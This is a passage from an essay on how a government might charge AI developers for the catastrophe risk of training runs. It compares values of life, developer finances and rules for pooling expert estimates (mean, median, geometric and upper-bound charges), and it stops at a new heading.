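Government agencies value deaths using a figure called the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain how American agencies arrive at it. Researchers ask people what they would pay to reduce their chance of dying this year by a small amount, often about 1 in 10,000, or infer this from the safety products people buy and the extra wages they accept for dangerous jobs. If the average person would pay $1,180 for that reduction, 10,000 people would together pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

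A figure derived from bicycle helmets can be applied to the end of humanity because the charge is for a small added risk to a great many people, which is what the method measures. On the median estimate, the run in the example raises each person's chance of dying by one in two million. At $1 million per life, that is worth 50 cents per person, or $4.1 billion for 8.2 billion people. On the upper bound, it is $7 per person. The method would not work for a run that added a risk of, say, 20%, because most people would not accept that risk for any sum.

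Deciding whose lives to count is harder. An American agency could count only Americans, or count everyone and value each life at the American figure.

| Lives counted | Value per life | Total harm | Median charge | Mean charge | Upper-bound charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 330 million Americans | $11.8 million | $3,900 trillion | $1.9 billion | $6.3 billion | $27 billion |
| 8.2 billion people | $1 million | $8,200 trillion | $4.1 billion | $13.3 billion | $57 billion |
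| 8.2 billion people | $11.8 million | $97,000 trillion | $48 billion | $157 billion | $677 billion |

The highest valuation is 25 times the lowest, a bigger gap than between the median and the 95th percentile. There is some precedent for counting foreigners, as Shulman and Thornley note that the Biden administration included harm to people abroad in its estimate of the damage from carbon dioxide. The $1 million in the worked example roughly reflects that people in poorer countries can pay less for safety. Many people would object to valuing lives that way, and an official who agreed with them would have to accept much larger charges.

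Agencies also discount future harms, at annual rates of 2% to 7% in the United States. A 7% rate cuts the value of a harm ten years away roughly in half. A harm fifty years away is valued eleven times as high at 2% as at 7%. The worked example includes no discounting. The researcher survey set no deadline, so an authority that used its answers would not know how many years to discount for.

Shulman and Thornley apply these methods to a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. They assume it would cut the chance of a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%. The benefits therefore exceed the cost even with the least favourable official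 figures. With $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and their own best guess of a 0.5-point reduction, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The arithmetic for reducing risk also applies to adding it, so an activity that raised the risk by 0.1 percentage points would owe at least $646 billion for American lives alone. However, Shulman and Thornley offer the 0.1 points as a judgment, which they illustrate but do not derive. The sceptics in the structured debate, who put the whole risk from AI this century at 0.12%, would reject any claim that AI safety work could achieve much of a 0.1-point reduction.

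Counting a trillion future people in full, at $1 million each, would make the harm more than 120 times larger and raise the median charge to about $500 billion. Shulman and Thornley advise governments against this. They argue that it would justify extreme sacrifices, such as deep cuts to pensions and medical care, for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would not tolerate it. They would value future generations only at what living people are willing to pay for their sake. If each American would pay $5 a year, that comes to $1.65 billion a year. This approach seems right for a charge too, since a charge needs voters' support to last, though it leaves out most of what some philosophers think is at stake.

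### The charge and the safety budget

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) estimates the amount worth spending to prevent harm, which is different from the harm a run might do. Someone whose life is worth $10 million by the agencies' method would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than the American GDP per person of about $85,000. In Jones's baseline case, the extinction risk is 1% over ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate a quarter. With no weight on future generations, the best budget is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years. Adding one future generation the same size as today's population raises it to 29.5%.

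Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, including extinction risks from 0% to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

The best budget for safety research rises much more slowly than the risk. Solving Jones's baseline model with the researchers' figures in place of 1% gives a budget of about 33% of GDP for the median, 44% for the mean and 57% for the 95th percentile. Switching from the median to the 95th percentile multiplies the charge by 14 but less than doubles the budget. These results stretch the model, since Jones tested risks only up to 10%, and nobody knows whether a third of GDP could usefully be spent on safety research. The choice matters more at the low end. With the sceptics' 0.12%, the best budget in the baseline model is zero, while the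 charge for the run is still $98 million.

The right charge might therefore raise far more or far less than a government should spend on safety. If the purpose is to fund research, the government could set a budget without resolving most of the dispute about the base estimate, provided it rejects the very low figures. It can't avoid that dispute if the charge is meant to price the risk.

### What developers can pay

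Anthropic's stock market listing lets us compare the charges with a leading developer's finances. The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to the end of September. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion available in cash, short-term investments and credit.

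| Base estimate | Charge | Share of market value | Share of available funds | Days of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $4.1 billion | 0.2% | 3% | 22 |
| Mean | $13.3 billion | 0.8% | 9% | 72 |
| Upper bound | $57.4 billion | 3.3% | 39% | 311 |

Anthropic could pay any of these charges once. Paying for several runs a year would be harder, because the company's market value reflects profits that investors expect in the future, and it is making very little money now. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that its operations generated about $3.45 billion in cash after capital spending in the first half of the year. Even the median charge for one run is more than that.

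Much of the money in the bank is also already committed. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) puts the company's commitments for computing and infrastructure at $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027. Tully adds that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of its main infrastructure contracts by value. After paying the $69.8 billion and one upper-bound charge, Anthropic would have about $19 billion of the September funds left, plus revenue and the roughly $81 billion the listing raised.

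A recurring charge would reduce Anthropic's market value. If investors expected the company to pay $57.4 billion every year indefinitely, and discounted future payments at 10% a year, they would value the total cost at $574 billion, about a third of the company. With a charge based on the median estimate, the total would be $41 billion, or about 2%.

Whether a developer goes ahead with a run depends on the run's value, not on the developer's wealth. Suppose the run is worth $20 billion to its developer after all other costs. The developer would pay the median or mean charge and go ahead. It would cancel the run if it faced the upper-bound charge or the ambiguity-averse charge, although the latter, at $22.1 billion, is only slightly more than the run is worth. The results would be very different if the run's share of the total risk changed.

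| Run's share of the total risk | Median charge | Mean charge | Upper-bound charge | Effect on a run worth $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $410 billion | $1.3 trillion | $5.7 trillion | Every base estimate stops it |
| 1 in 100,000 | $4.1 billion | $13.3 billion | $57.4 billion | The choice decides |
| 1 in 10 million | $41 million | $133 million | $574 million | No base estimate stops it |

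At a share of 1 in 1,000, the upper-bound charge is higher than the $5.1 trillion market value of Apple, the most valuable company on ABC News's list. At 1 in 10 million, the charge from the same base estimate is about three days of Anthropic's revenue. For a run worth $20 billion, choosing the 95th percentile over the median changes whether the charge exceeds the run's value only if the run's share is between about 1 in 290,000 and 1 in 20,000. For a more valuable run, this range would cover higher shares, but its top would still be 14 times its bottom, because the 95th percentile is 14 times the median.

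A charge that stops a run is not necessarily too high. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model a planner who weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction, and find that the planner would pay heavily to reduce even a low risk. Where the risk cannot fall to zero, the planner may prefer not to develop AI that can replace all human labour. That preference depends on assuming a limit to how much better off extra wealth can make people. Without that limit, the gains from growth can outweigh the chance of extinction, although the planner would still pay a lot to reduce it. If every base estimate produces a prohibitive charge, a government should check its inputs, but also consider that the run may be a bad idea.

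### Errors in the other inputs

How cautious a charge is depends on both the base estimate and the value of a life, because the formula multiplies them. Arguments about the estimate can therefore hide arguments about the value of a life. The median with $14 million per life gives the same charge as the 95th percentile with $1 million, and the median with $3.24 million gives the same charge as the mean with $1 million. An authority could say it had adopted the most moderate base estimate and still charge $48 billion for the run by applying the Department of Transportation's $11.8 million to everyone in the world.

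The run's share of the risk is probably the least certain input, since the surveys do not cover it. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of the harm and the total risk are each uncertain by a typical factor of 5, and the run's share by a factor of 10. If the errors are independent, the squared logarithms of these factors add up, and the charge is uncertain by a factor of about 25. Knowing the total risk exactly would reduce this to about 17, while knowing the run's share exactly would reduce it to about 10.

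The errors also have different effects. A mistake in the total risk or in the value of a life makes every developer's charge too high or too low by the same proportion, whereas a mistake in a run's share can result in the same charge for a dangerous run as for a safe one. Take two runs, each worth $20 billion to its developer, with true shares of 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. Based on the median, the correct charges are $410 million and $41 billion, so only the safer run would go ahead. If the authority cannot tell the runs apart and assesses both at 1 in 100,000, each charge is $4.1 billion and both go ahead. Using the mean raises each charge to $13.3 billion, and both still go ahead. Using the 95th percentile raises each to $57.4 billion and stops both, even though the correct charge for the safer run would then be only $5.7 billion.

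## Should the charge follow the mean or the median?

Suppose a regulator asks several experts about a training run and gives each of them some chance of having the right model of the danger. The regulator's own probability of catastrophe is then the weighted average of their estimates:

P(catastrophe) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is an expert's estimate, and each w is the chance that this expert is right. The weights add up to 1. Multiplying the weighted mean by the value of the harm gives society's expected loss from the run. A developer that must pay this amount in advance will go ahead only if the run is worth more to it than that.

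If the five estimates from the first section (0.5, 1.5, 3, 10 and 35 in a million) get equal weight and the harm is $1,000 trillion, the expected loss is $10 billion. A charge of that size would stop a run worth $6 billion to its developer. A charge based on the median estimate would be $3 billion and would let the run go ahead, leaving the developer $3 billion better off and society as a whole $4 billion worse off in expectation.

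The mean also rewards precautions by the right amount. Suppose a safety measure addresses most of what worries the most pessimistic expert, cutting that expert's estimate from 35 to 10 and leaving the others unchanged. The mean charge falls by $5 billion, so the developer will spend up to $5 billion on the measure. The median charge doesn't fall. Another measure might halve only the middle estimate, from 3 to 1.5. This would save the developer $1.5 billion under the median charge, although it reduces the expected loss by only $300 million.

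Pruss (2023) arrives at the average without assuming that any expert is right. A committee that decides by adding up its members' expected utilities will act as if it had averaged their probabilities. Pruss admits that adding expected utilities is plausible but not proven to be the right choice.

The mean also stays consistent when a regulator splits the risk into parts. Suppose three experts all put the total risk of a run at one in a million, but the first attributes all of it to a bioweapon, the second to a war and the third to a loss of control over the AI. The median estimate for each danger is zero, so a regulator who based a separate charge on each median would charge nothing in total. The mean for each danger is one in three million, and the three means add up to the experts' shared estimate of one in a million. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay in favour of the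 mean, uses a similar example against other pooling rules.

### What the argument assumes

A survey average gives every respondent the same weight, which makes sense only if they are all equally likely to be right. In the structured debate between sceptics and concerned experts, the sceptics' final median was 0.12% and the concerned experts' was 20%. Weighting the two equally gives about 10%. Someone who gives the concerned camp a 10% chance of being right gets 2.1%, and someone who gives it a 1% chance gets 0.32%. For the training run in the previous section, where the charge was the total risk times $82 billion, these figures produce charges of $8.2 billion, $1.7 billion and $260 million. A regulator who uses the mean therefore has to judge how likely each camp is to be right. But even a 1% weight on the concerned camp more than doubles the sceptics' charge of $98 million.

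Averaging can also be wrong when experts have separate evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who each start at 50%, study different evidence and end up at 25%. Someone who knew this should go down to 10%, because they have two independent reasons to doubt the event. If both experts had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the right answer would be 50%. No kind of average can give these answers, since they lie outside the range of the estimates. This is probably a minor problem for AI risk, where most experts have read the same arguments and seen the same models.

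Multiplying the experts' average probability by their average harm gives the average expected loss only if their estimates of harm are uncorrelated with their probabilities. Suppose one expert sees a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1,000 trillion, and another sees a nine-in-a-million chance of losing $8,200 trillion. Their expected losses are $1 billion and $74 billion, which average about $37 billion. Multiplying the average probability by the average harm gives only $23 billion. People who think a catastrophe is more likely may well expect a worse one, so a regulator should average the expected losses rather than the probabilities.

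The developer must also be able to pay, since a judgment-proof company would ignore any part of a later bill that it couldn't cover. Collecting the money before the run solves this, because a developer that can't raise it can't start.

Finally, the derivation treats a 1% chance of a disaster as no worse than a certain loss 1% as large. Many people would pay more than that to avoid the risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that a risk is at least as bad as its expected loss, whether or not one is averse to risk. Risk aversion is therefore a reason to charge more than the mean, and it does not support using a median below the mean.

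### A floor under very low estimates

Ord and colleagues are mainly concerned with reports that put the chance of a disaster at something like one in a billion. Such a figure is the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

They suppose that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. Together these add a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, a thousand times the figure in the report. With a harm of $1,000 trillion, the charge rises from $1 million to $1 billion.

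A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if they all applied the scrutiny of the top journals. They also cite hospital studies in which about 1% to 2% of drug doses were wrong, even though patients' lives could depend on them.

Their best example is a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, which put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, far higher than the risk the analysis reported. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a real flaw. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but anyone alive to do the analysis would find that the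 Earth had survived, however dangerous the universe was. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was below one in a trillion, so correcting a flaw does not always raise the estimated risk.

Arguments that AI will never threaten humanity are much less exact than particle physics. The sceptical philosopher David Thorstad put the risk at 0.00002% by 2070. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the reasoning behind such a figure is wrong, and a 10% risk of catastrophe if it is. The total risk becomes about 0.5%, and the charge for the $82 billion example rises from about $16,000 to $410 million. The 5% and 10% are invented, but a regulator would have to choose much smaller numbers to bring the charge back near $16,000.

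The correction suits the output of a calculation better than a person's overall judgment, which may already allow for being wrong. Thorstad's figure may be an overall judgment, in which case adding a floor would count the same doubt twice. A regulator should ask assessors which kind of figure they are giving. The formula also lowers estimates close to 100%, but this changes the charge much less. With the same 5% and 10%, Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% falls to about 95.5%.

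According to Ord and colleagues, a second, independent argument lowers the floor, so a developer could earn a low charge even though no argument is ever certain. If two independent safety assessments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, both will be flawed only one time in a million, and the $1 billion charge in the first example would fall to about $2 million. But assessors who rely on the same tests of the same model would not be independent and might well make the same mistake.

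The floor matters most for a median charge. Suppose three of five experts estimate the risk at one in a billion, and the other two at 10 in a million and 35 in a million. A floor of one in a million raises the median charge from $1 million to $1 billion, but the mean charge only from $9 billion to $9.6 billion.

### The case for the median

The derivation of the mean assumes that the answers can be trusted, but some will be careless, confused or dishonest. On a panel of 21 people, one member who switches from 1% to 100% raises the mean by 4.7 percentage points. The same switch can move the median no further than the next-highest answer. To push the median above every honest answer, someone would have to control a majority of the panel.

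The median is also easy to explain, since half the experts think the risk is higher and half think it is lower. The 2022 forecasting tournament that Hadshar describes reported medians as its main results, and nuclear regulators have used both medians and means.

A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a good example of the mean being misleading. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at one in 10. The mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. Another commenter replies with an example that uses the same numbers. Ten people are asked for the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine guess from the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The mean is much better than the median in this case, because the tenth person looks the sequence up, finds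 that it occurs in every variant of the virus that causes Covid-19, and says one in 10.

AI risk differs from the lottery in that nobody can look up the true odds, and the people who give high estimates are not all making an obvious mistake. A large survey will include some careless high answers, but a regulator can ask respondents for their reasons and reject answers that rest on a misreading of the question. The median is the same whether the worried half of the panel says 6% or 60%, even if every one of them has thought carefully.

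The median can also be unstable. When a panel is split almost evenly between two estimates, replacing one member can move the median from one estimate to the other.

The median minimises the average size of the error, and the mean minimises the average squared error. Squared error is closer to the real loss from a wrong charge, which favours the mean. A charge that is slightly wrong changes only close decisions, so little is lost. Doubling the error changes about twice as many decisions and makes the average mistake about twice as harmful, so the total loss is roughly four times as large.

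### Honest answers

Experts who know their answers will set a charge may try to influence it. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied groups in which each person has a favourite outcome and likes other outcomes less the further they are from it on either side. If such a group chooses the median of the reported favourites, nobody can gain by misreporting.

In the five estimates, for example, the median is 3 in a million, and the expert who believes 10 would like it to be higher. Reporting 1,000 instead of 10 changes nothing, because both are above the median. Reporting less than 3 could only lower the result. The middle expert already has the charge he or she wants. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), a survey of the field, notes that this protection against misreporting extends to groups, so the two most worried experts could not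 gain by coordinating their answers.

Using the mean gives experts an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the most worried expert wants a charge based on 35 in a million, but the mean of the five honest estimates is 10 in a million. By reporting 160, this expert can raise the mean to 35 and the charge from $10 billion to $35 billion. The other four could respond by reporting zero, but the most worried expert could then report 175 to bring the mean back to 35. Experts can overstate such small probabilities by much more than they can understate them, so a mean charge can turn into an upper-bound charge if everyone answers strategically.

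People behave this way, at least in laboratories. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, asked groups to divide a budget between public projects. Under the mean rule, when the best strategy was easy to see, participants voted as the theory predicts, which usually means voting for extreme allocations. The results under a version of the median rule were mixed, so one shouldn't assume that people will answer honestly just because it is in their interest.

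Strategic voting does limited damage when the average preference is near the middle of the scale. Renault and Trannoy (2011) calculated that if the average is halfway between 0 and 1, strategic voting in a large group moves the result by at most about 0.2. A weighted median could be anywhere on the scale. But estimates of a few in a million are almost at the bottom of the scale.

Another remedy is to restrict the answers people can give. Rosar (2015), in *Continuous decisions by a committee*, shows that when members' private information is uniformly distributed, the average serves the group better than the median if someone chooses the permitted range optimally. In the five-expert example, with a ceiling of 50 in a million, the most worried expert would report 50 and the others would report zero, so the mean would be 10, the same as with honest answers. With a ceiling of 100 the mean would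 be 20, and with a ceiling of 20 it would be 8. Whoever sets the ceiling would strongly influence the charge, and would need a good idea of the answers beforehand.

Moulin's theorem also covers rules other than the plain median. It shows that any rule that is immune to misreporting, treats everyone equally and never picks an outcome the whole group would want to change must be the median of people's answers and some fixed ballots, with fewer fixed ballots than people. A regulator could add two ballots of 100% to the five experts' answers. The median of all seven is 10 in a million, which here equals the mean of the experts' honest answers. With four such ballots, the median would be 35 in a million, the highest of the experts' estimates.

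The need for honest answers is therefore a reason to use a fixed percentile, though not necessarily the 50th. If estimates are lognormal, as in the previous section, the mean is at about the 79th percentile when the typical spread is a factor of 5 and the 87th when it is a factor of 10. A regulator could use an earlier survey to pick a percentile in this range. If it kept to that percentile after seeing the new answers, the charge would be close to one based on the mean, without rewarding exaggeration.

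*Level-Strategyproof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) extends Moulin's work to experts who give probabilities for a scale of outcomes, such as disasters that kill more than a million, 100 million or 800 million people. The paper considers events that are too distant or too catastrophic for anyone to pay the experts for accuracy. Under its rules, no expert can misreport to bring the group's probability of crossing any threshold closer to their true estimate.

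One of these rules matches the mean when every expert is certain. If three out of ten are sure of disaster and seven are sure of safety, it gives 30%. But it adds fixed ballots spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and nearly all of them are far above a few in a million. So it gives the highest of the five small estimates here, 35 in a million.

None of these rules can make people report what they believe if they want a charge that doesn't match their belief. An expert who believes the risk is 10 in a million, but works for a developer and wants no charge, will report zero under either the median or the mean.

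### Other ways to find the middle

A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. A geometric mean multiplies n estimates together and takes the nth root. The geometric mean of odds does the same with odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and converts the result back to a probability:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where o = p / (1 − p)

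For estimates of 0.1% and 25%, the mean is 12.6%, the geometric mean is 1.6% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.8%. The median of two estimates is the same as their mean. For probabilities of a few in a million, the two geometric means are almost identical.

| Rule | Result for the five estimates, in a million | Charge | Charge if the lowest estimate becomes zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | $10 billion | $9.9 billion |
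| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest | 4.8 | $4.8 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Geometric mean | 3.8 | $3.8 billion | $0 |
| Median | 3 | $3 billion | $3 billion |

A single answer of zero makes either geometric mean zero. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a few of the 1,321 respondents could have reduced the charge to zero this way. Analysts usually replace zeros with a small number, but then the charge depends on which number they choose. If 5% of respondents answer zero, using a replacement ten times smaller lowers the geometric mean by about 11%.

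The trimmed mean still works when some experts answer zero, but it doesn't prevent strategic answers. The expert who believes the risk is 10 in a million could report 25.5, which would not be trimmed and would raise the result from 4.8 to exactly 10.

Supporters of geometric means argue that the ordinary mean wastes information from confident experts. If one expert says 10% and another says 0.1%, the mean is about 5%. It is still about 5% if the second expert says one in a trillion, although a trustworthy expert would need extraordinary evidence to say that. The geometric mean of odds falls from 1.0% to about one in three million, which would cut the charge in the $82 billion example from roughly $850 million to $27,000.

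*Average probabilities, not log odds* replies that the expert who said 10% may have known the reasons for a very low figure and rejected them on good grounds. If the event matters enough, that possibility should affect the decision more than the exact number of zeros in the other expert's estimate. This seems right for a charge. An extra zero in a sceptic's estimate may reflect only a habit of writing small numbers, and the chance that the sceptic's argument is wrong is a reason to distrust such a low figure anyway.

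A more technical argument for geometric pooling is that it gives the same result whether a regulator updates the estimates on new evidence before or after combining them. Suppose an accident occurs that both experts consider ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not, so each multiplies his or her odds by ten. The expert who said 0.1% now says about 1%, and the one who said 25% now says 77%. The mean of the new estimates is 39%, but averaging the old estimates and then updating the average gives 59%. The geometric mean of odds gives 15% either way.

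The mean gives two answers here only because the weights stayed the same. The accident was much less surprising to the worried expert, so it is also evidence that this expert has the better model. Updating the weights by the ordinary rules of probability changes them from 50:50 to about 24:76, which makes the weighted mean of the new estimates 59%. A regulator who uses the mean should revise the weights as events favour some experts over others.

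### What forecasting records can show

Geometric pooling has done better than the mean in practice. Across 847 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the geometric mean of odds had an average squared error of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. All three methods gave more weight to recent forecasts.

A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* suggests one reason why geometric pooling can do better, and tests it by simulation. The simulated experts watch a situation develop, but each stops watching at a different, unknown time. The outcome becomes clearer over time, so those who watch longest tend to have the most extreme probabilities. Geometric pooling does better because it gives extreme answers more influence. The commenter adds that finding the best method requires testing in each setting.

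There is little reason to think that the people with the most extreme answers about AI catastrophe know the most. In the forecasting tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had no meaningful correlation with views about the risk by 2100. The accuracy scores also barely distinguish between tiny probabilities. If a disaster doesn't happen, a forecast of one in a million has a squared error of one in a trillion, and a forecast of ten in a million has one of 100 in a trillion. Neither error would show up in an average score such as 0.116, but the second forecast makes the charge ten times as high.

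### Do means mislead?

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a contest essay, concludes that the best estimate of the risk from out-of-control artificial general intelligence is about 1.6%, if someone builds it. Its author surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves at least marginally expert. The respondents estimated the probability of each of six steps to catastrophe. One step is that safe systems are harder to build than unsafe ones, and another is that a misbehaving system gains enough power to take control from humanity.

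Multiplying the group's typical answers for the six steps gives 18.7%. When respondents estimated the overall risk directly, their typical answer was 23.2%. The essay's lower figure, 1.6%, is the geometric mean of odds across 5,000 simulations. Each simulation picks a random respondent's answer separately for each step, then multiplies the six answers.

Most of the results are low because each is a product of several probabilities, and one small probability keeps the product small. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%. A sixth step can't raise that, even if it is certain, because no probability can exceed 100%. About half of the simulations came out below 3%, and about 5% of them came out at 50% or more. The essay concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world and that "means are misleading".

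The method comes from a paper on why we have seen no alien civilisations. The essay quotes Scott Alexander's example of God flipping a coin to create either 10 billion alien civilisations or none. The mean is 5 billion, but seeing none would be no surprise. The essay adds its own example of a retailer who learns that people have 1.97 legs on average, orders trousers to fit that number, and sells none.

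These examples work because nobody lives in the average universe or has the average number of legs. But a company that sold single shoes would need the average to work out that a million people need 1.97 million shoes. An expected loss depends on the average in the same way. If a coin flip decides whether a training run has a risk of zero or 20 in a million, then before anyone sees the coin, the chance of catastrophe is 10 in a million, and a charge for the run should reflect that.

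The arithmetic mean of the essay's simulations is about 9.65%, six times its headline figure of 1.6%. The essay's results show that 1.6% can't be the overall probability in its model, because if 5% of possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points. For the $82 billion example, 1.6% gives a charge of $1.3 billion and 9.65% gives $7.9 billion. The 1.6% geometric figure is also fragile, rising to about 7% when the most extreme answers are removed.

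Even 9.65% may be too low as a summary of the respondents' beliefs, because the simulations mix different people's answers. Suppose one person gives 10% for each of two steps and another gives 90% for each. Their own overall estimates are 1% and 81%, which average 41%, but mixing their answers at random gives a mean of 25%. People who are optimistic about one step are often optimistic about others, and the essay acknowledges that its method has trouble with such correlations.

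The essay is right that the spread of the risk matters for some decisions. Suppose the run with an equal chance of adding no risk or 20 in a million is worth $12 billion to its developer. With a harm of $1,000 trillion, the mean charge is $10 billion, so the run goes ahead with an expected net benefit of $2 billion. If a test could first show whether the run was safe or dangerous, the developer would go ahead with a safe run and gain $12 billion, while a $20 billion charge would stop a dangerous one. The expected net benefit would be half of $12 billion, or $6 billion, so the test would be worth up to $4 billion. Two runs with the same mean risk can differ greatly in how much it is worth spending to investigate them. That is a good reason to fund research and revise the charge when the results arrive, but until then the charge should follow the mean.

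Some people who accept this would still pool the experts' estimates geometrically. They treat each estimate as a noisy reading of the same evidence, which a regulator should use to form its own view, and they take an arithmetic mean only over the uncertainty that remains. The expected-harm argument can't rule this out, because it shows only that the charge should follow the regulator's own probability, which need not be the simple average of a survey. But the experts' estimates of AI risk don't look like noisy readings of one quantity. The sceptics and the concerned experts in the structured debate understood each other and still barely changed their estimates, which suggests that they have different models of the world, at most one of which is roughly right. A weighted arithmetic mean is then the correct way to pool their estimates, although the weights are hard to choose.

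## Should the charge follow an upper bound?

A regulator that can't justify its weights could base the charge on the highest credible estimate instead of an average. The case for this comes mainly from environmental policy, where officials often have to decide about a new substance or process with no record of accidents. But "upper bound" can mean at least three things, and for AI they lead to very different charges.

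### Three kinds of upper bound

One kind of upper bound is a high percentile of the experts' answers. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the 95th percentile was 70%. At a total risk of 70%, the charge for the training run in the earlier example is $57.4 billion (70% of $82 billion).

Another possible upper bound is the top of a single person's range. Geoffrey Hinton's range is 10% to 20%, and its top, read as a forecast of extinction, gives a charge of $16.4 billion. A sceptic whose best guess is 0.12% might have a range that stops at 1%, which gives $820 million. A percentile of the experts' best guesses doesn't include each expert's own uncertainty. If those best guesses are lognormal with a typical spread of a factor of 5, their 95th percentile is 14 times the median. Including each expert's own uncertainty would raise that to about 42 times the median if it is as large as the disagreement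 between experts.

The third kind is the worst case that a model allows, with every assumption set to its most dangerous value. If, in the model, any large run might produce an AI nobody can control, the worst case is that this run does. The charge is then the whole value of the harm, $8,200 trillion.

*The Perils of Prudence*, a 1986 article by Nichols and Zeckhauser, illustrates the difference with an example from American cancer regulation. When the Environmental Protection Agency used the 95% confidence limit within its chosen model, the estimated risk usually rose by a factor of two or three. Its choice of the most cautious model for extrapolating from high doses to low ones often raised the estimate by a factor of hundreds or thousands. A confidence limit can therefore seem cautious but leave out most of the uncertainty. The survey percentile is better in this respect because the respondents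 presumably have different models in mind.

### The arguments for caution

If the charge is too high, it delays a useful model and the government can lower it next year, but a charge that is too low may let a fatal training run go ahead, and nobody could correct that mistake afterwards. This is the reasoning behind the precautionary principle. Kysar (2010), in *Ecologic*, quotes the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

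Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the precautionary principle offers no guidance at all. Costanza and Cornwell want to put the principle into practice, but even they accept in *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty* (1992) that it doesn't tell a government how much to spend on precautions.

Irreversibility is also a weaker reason for a high estimate than it seems, because the $8,200 trillion already includes everyone's death. It does give a reason to wait, but waiting is only useful if people learn something in the meantime. Suppose a run is worth $12 billion, and a regulator thinks the sceptics in the structured debate, who put the risk at 0.12%, and the concerned experts, who put it at 20%, are equally likely to be right. The expected harm is $8.2 billion, so going ahead now is worth about $3.8 billion. Suppose also that waiting a year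 would cost a tenth of the run's value. If the year settles the dispute, the regulator can allow the run if the sceptics are right and block it otherwise, so waiting is worth $5.4 billion. If the year settles nothing, waiting is worth $2.6 billion.

Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of settling the dispute within the year is above about 43%. A charge based on 20% would be $16.4 billion and would stop the run regardless of that chance. Even one of the structured debate's best test questions is likely to close only about 5% of the gap, so one year looks far too short to settle the dispute.

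Another argument is that the developer expects to profit from the run, while the people endangered by it never agreed to the risk. Kysar explains that market societies usually make the government show that an activity is harmful before restricting it. Under Costanza and Cornwell's "precautionary polluter pays principle", the firm would have to show that the activity is safe. This seems fair when the firm gets most of the benefits. But suppose a run is worth $20 billion to its developer and another $50 billion to users. A charge of $57.4 billion would stop it, although the expected harm based on the researchers' mean estimate is only $13.3 billion.

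The developer is also best placed to reduce uncertainty about the risk. Perrings (1989), in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, argues that a firm doing something new has little incentive to look for "Thalidomide-type" results, named after the sedative that caused severe birth defects. Perrings proposes basing a payment on the "worst believable case" and revising it as knowledge improves.

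The five expert estimates from the first section had a mean of 10 in a million and a maximum of 35. If new research persuaded all five experts to say 10, then with a harm of $1,000 trillion, the mean charge would stay at $10 billion, but the upper-bound charge would fall from $35 billion to $10 billion. A developer facing the upper-bound charge would therefore spend up to $25 billion on that research. A mean charge gives much less reward for resolving doubt, because if the current mean is a sensible forecast, research should leave it unchanged on average.

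This is probably the best argument for an upper bound, but $25 billion is more than the research is worth to society, because society gains only if the results change a decision. The developer also saves the money if it persuades the experts of something false, so it should pay for the tests but let somebody else run them.

### A deposit instead of a tax

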